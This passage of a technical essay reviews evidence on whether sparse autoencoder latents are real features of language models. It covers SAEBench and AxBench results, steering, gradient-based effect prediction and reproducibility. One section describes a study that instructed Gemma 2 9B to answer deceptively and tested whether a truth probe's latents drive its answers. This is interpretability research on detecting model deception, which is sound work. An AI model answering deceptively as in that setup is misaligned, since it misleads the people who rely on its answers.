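| Reconstruction | The model still predicts text well from the SAE's copy of its activations | Many | No |
| Automated interpretability | A description of a latent predicts when it is active | Few | No |
| Sparse probing | One latent can recognise a given concept | Moderate | Yes |
| Absorption | General latents have few gaps | Many | Yes |
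| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablating latents for gender helps a biased classifier to recognise professions | Moderate | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablating latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Many | Yes |
| RAVEL | The model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speak French | Many | Yes |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else | – | No |

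No single number of active latents suited every test, although Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. The ranking of the designs also changed from test to test. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the worst at reconstruction, but the large ones with more than 200 active latents were the best at sparse probing. The Gated design reconstructed better than the P-annealing design but had more absorption.

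A pragmatist would predict the results so far, but Matryoshka's five wins count against the pragmatic reading. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced a first version of SAEBench, without Matryoshka SAEs, they concluded that "there is no one ideal SAE configuration". After adding Matryoshka SAEs in March 2025, they wrote that a large one might do well across a range of tasks. A better method had removed some of the apparent dependence on the task, as a realist would expect.

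The five tests serve related purposes, however. Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to reduce absorption, which leaves gaps in a dictionary's general latents. A dictionary with these gaps will also tend to do badly on tests that need a few latents to cover a whole concept. In addition, the advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M.

### Rankings that change by chance

A ranking can also change because the tests are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed, and calculated how large a difference between two scores must be to be reliable. The threshold is 0.004 for a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, but 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents ablated, which is nearly as large as the SAE's average score of 0.094 on that test.

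SCR and TPP have a worse problem. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial activations with known directions, SAEs that recovered the directions better got lower SCR scores when many latents were ablated. Chanin advises against using either test. Following that advice would remove two of Matryoshka's five wins.

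Chanin also measured how far different tests agree on which SAE is best. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. The second figure gives a pragmatist little evidence that every task has its own best dictionary, because only 7 of the 34 scores could distinguish the variants from one another once Chanin allowed for differences between training seeds. Tests that mostly measure noise will disagree whether or not the best dictionary depends on the task.

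The correlation of 0.44 is more informative, and suggests that a dictionary that is good for one task tends to be fairly good for others. It is still weak evidence, because two random rankings of four SAEs have a correlation of at least 0.4 about three times in eight, and many of the scores come from versions of the same test.

### Recognising a concept and writing about it

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

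The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The total is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

In one later example, a model steered with a latent for alcohol correctly explained how to say "good evening" in French, then added a warning to drink responsibly. The answer received three ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

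| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
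| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering. Their detection was weak largely because of the latents' labels, since choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But this did not improve steering.

The methods ranked very differently on the two tasks. Linear probes were among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. Across the nine methods scored on both, the rank correlation is about 0.33, which is compatible with no relation given so few methods.

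This result supports the pragmatic prediction over plain realism, but probably by less than two to one. Most of these methods learn one direction at a time from labelled examples and don't decompose the network, so a realist wouldn't have expected those directions to be the network's features. The result also does little to separate the pragmatic reading from the perspectival one. A probe learns whatever separates two sets of texts, so there is no particular reason to expect it to steer well, and ReFT-r1, which was trained for both tasks, did well at both.

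### A better case for SAEs

SAEs have performed better in later work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, had given their posts. For each of 11 forums, they looked for latents whose activity matched a tag, removed those with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored close to LoRA's AxBench result of about 0.6. SAEs had scored below 0.2 on that model.

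The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without a good latent, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first. LoRA's score also came from the older concepts, which may have been harder, since prompting did better with the new tags too. Prompting still beat the SAEs, and the approach failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and see more value in it for research than for products.

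Steering hardly got worse when the latents were no longer filtered by their effect on the output. Latents chosen for when they were active also worked for changing the output. This matters for the strong claim because success at one task did carry over to another.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) provides a smaller example from outside language. The study fed SAE latents into a module that corrects a driving system's choice of route, which reduced the error in the planned path by 3.44%. An encoder of the same size, trained from random weights on the driving task alone, reduced it by 2.86%. The SAE was therefore slightly more useful, even though it was trained without the driving task. This is some evidence against the strong claim, though the gap is small and the SAE's extra training may explain it.

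### Scores that fail to predict interventions

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found much less carry-over. Researchers often choose latents whose activity correlates with some behaviour, then intervene on them to change it. This can fail. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, and later layers use only the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, so a probe would predict that raising it by 1 will change the output, but the output stays the same.

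Their alternative uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes:

predicted effect = average of (edit · gradient)

The edit is the change the intervention makes to the activation. In the simple case, the gradient for the first number is zero, so the formula correctly predicts no effect.

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. For ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents active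 only on earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues counted as misses.

The choice of latents was affected too. In 28 comparisons, the gradient score ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first 16 times. A statistical measure of importance based on activity did so 3 times, and the size of the probe's coefficient did so once. In an example chosen afterwards, Gemma-2-9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the importance measure ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

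It is unsurprising that the gradient does well, since it comes from the same network computation that the intervention changes. It becomes less accurate when the intervention is much stronger than the latent's normal activity. The poor results for correlation and probes are more relevant here, because they mean that how useful a latent is for predicting behaviour can be a poor guide to how useful it is for changing that behaviour.

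These findings are compatible with those of Jørgensen and Hansen, who applied strong steering to every token, only had to bring a topic into the text, and kept only the best matches. Guo and colleagues instead measured changes in the probability of one specific answer. Even the relation between detection and steering may therefore depend on the task.

### Reading the truth without controlling the answer

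Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and had it label 1,600 factual statements true or false. They ranked an SAE's 16,384 latents twice, once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to the latent's activity.

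The two lists shared 22 of their top 200 latents, or 11%. Ablating 16 shared latents changed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating equally large sets that only the probe ranked highly changed about 6%, and ablating random sets changed 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

The order of the three groups was the same across five repetitions, but the gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half the statements and tested them on the rest. The shared latents then changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%. Some gap was inevitable because the shared latents were chosen partly by how sensitive the answer was to them.

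Another of their results suggests that the mismatch comes partly from how they measured what the probe reads. A latent's direction can match the probe's even if the latent is rarely active on these statements. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity and ablated the 16 latents that contributed most to the probe's score, 17.6% of the answers changed. Ablating the 16 shared latents changed fewer answers, even though the new selection did not use the model's sensitivity. What a probe reads may therefore predict what drives behaviour better than the 11% overlap implies.

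### Whether reproducible latents are more useful

A link between reproducibility and usefulness would be the strongest evidence against the strong claim. Stable latents matter more than unstable ones for reconstruction and next-token prediction, but the SAE is trained on reconstruction, so this is little evidence about other tasks.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide a better test. They built a dictionary from the most reproducible latents and compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE on four SAEBench tests. The last column gives the smallest reliable difference that Chanin calculated for the nearest available version of each test. This is only a rough guide, because Chanin used a different SAE.

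| Test | Ordinary | Reproducible | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.656 | 0.673 | +0.017 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 | +0.032 | 0.016 |
| SCR | 0.269 | 0.258 | −0.011 | 0.031 |
| TPP | 0.107 | 0.090 | −0.017 | 0.083 |

The dictionaries differ by more than the noise on only one of the four tests, interpretability. The gain there means that the latents are easier to describe, which SAEs trained on random networks can also achieve.

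Comparisons between designs and between training lengths don't show a link between stability and usefulness either. L1 training gave far more stable latents than TopK on GPT-2, yet SAEs with an L1 penalty scored lower than other designs on five of SAEBench's eight tests. The networks and training recipes differed, so that comparison is only suggestive. More training data made Ghosh and colleagues' latents more reproducible but barely more useful, and most of the SAEBench scores that Karvonen and colleagues tracked were close to their final level after a tenth of the training.

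If a link between stability and usefulness did appear, it could simply reflect how common the latents are. Stable latents tend to be more common, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes, and a latent that is active on many texts has more opportunities to be useful. A fair comparison would need stable and unstable latents that are equally common. The current data neither establish the link nor rule it out, and the strong claim has not been refuted mainly because nobody has tested it well.

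### Why success at one task may not explain another

Realists reply that success needs an explanation, which is the no-miracles argument again. It has some force here because random latents changed only 1% of the answers in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, so something about the other latents explains their larger effect.

A pragmatist can accept this and still deny that the explanation is general. If a linear probe detects a concept well because it has found the network's real feature for that concept, it should also steer well, but Wu and colleagues found that it usually doesn't. The realist can answer that a network may carry information that its later layers don't use, as in the example of the two equal numbers. Detection then depends on what the activations contain, and steering on what the later layers use. Both are facts about the network, which counts against instrumentalism. But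 because they are different facts, the realist no longer has a single explanation for success at both tasks, which is close to the strong claim.

The realist's best remaining evidence is the overlap between tasks. Tiwari and colleagues' two top-200 lists share 22 latents, when about 2.4 would be expected by chance. Those 22 may be real features, useful for both reading and controlling the network. However, both lists concern how the model treats true and false statements, so the tasks are too closely related for the overlap to count for much against the strong claim.
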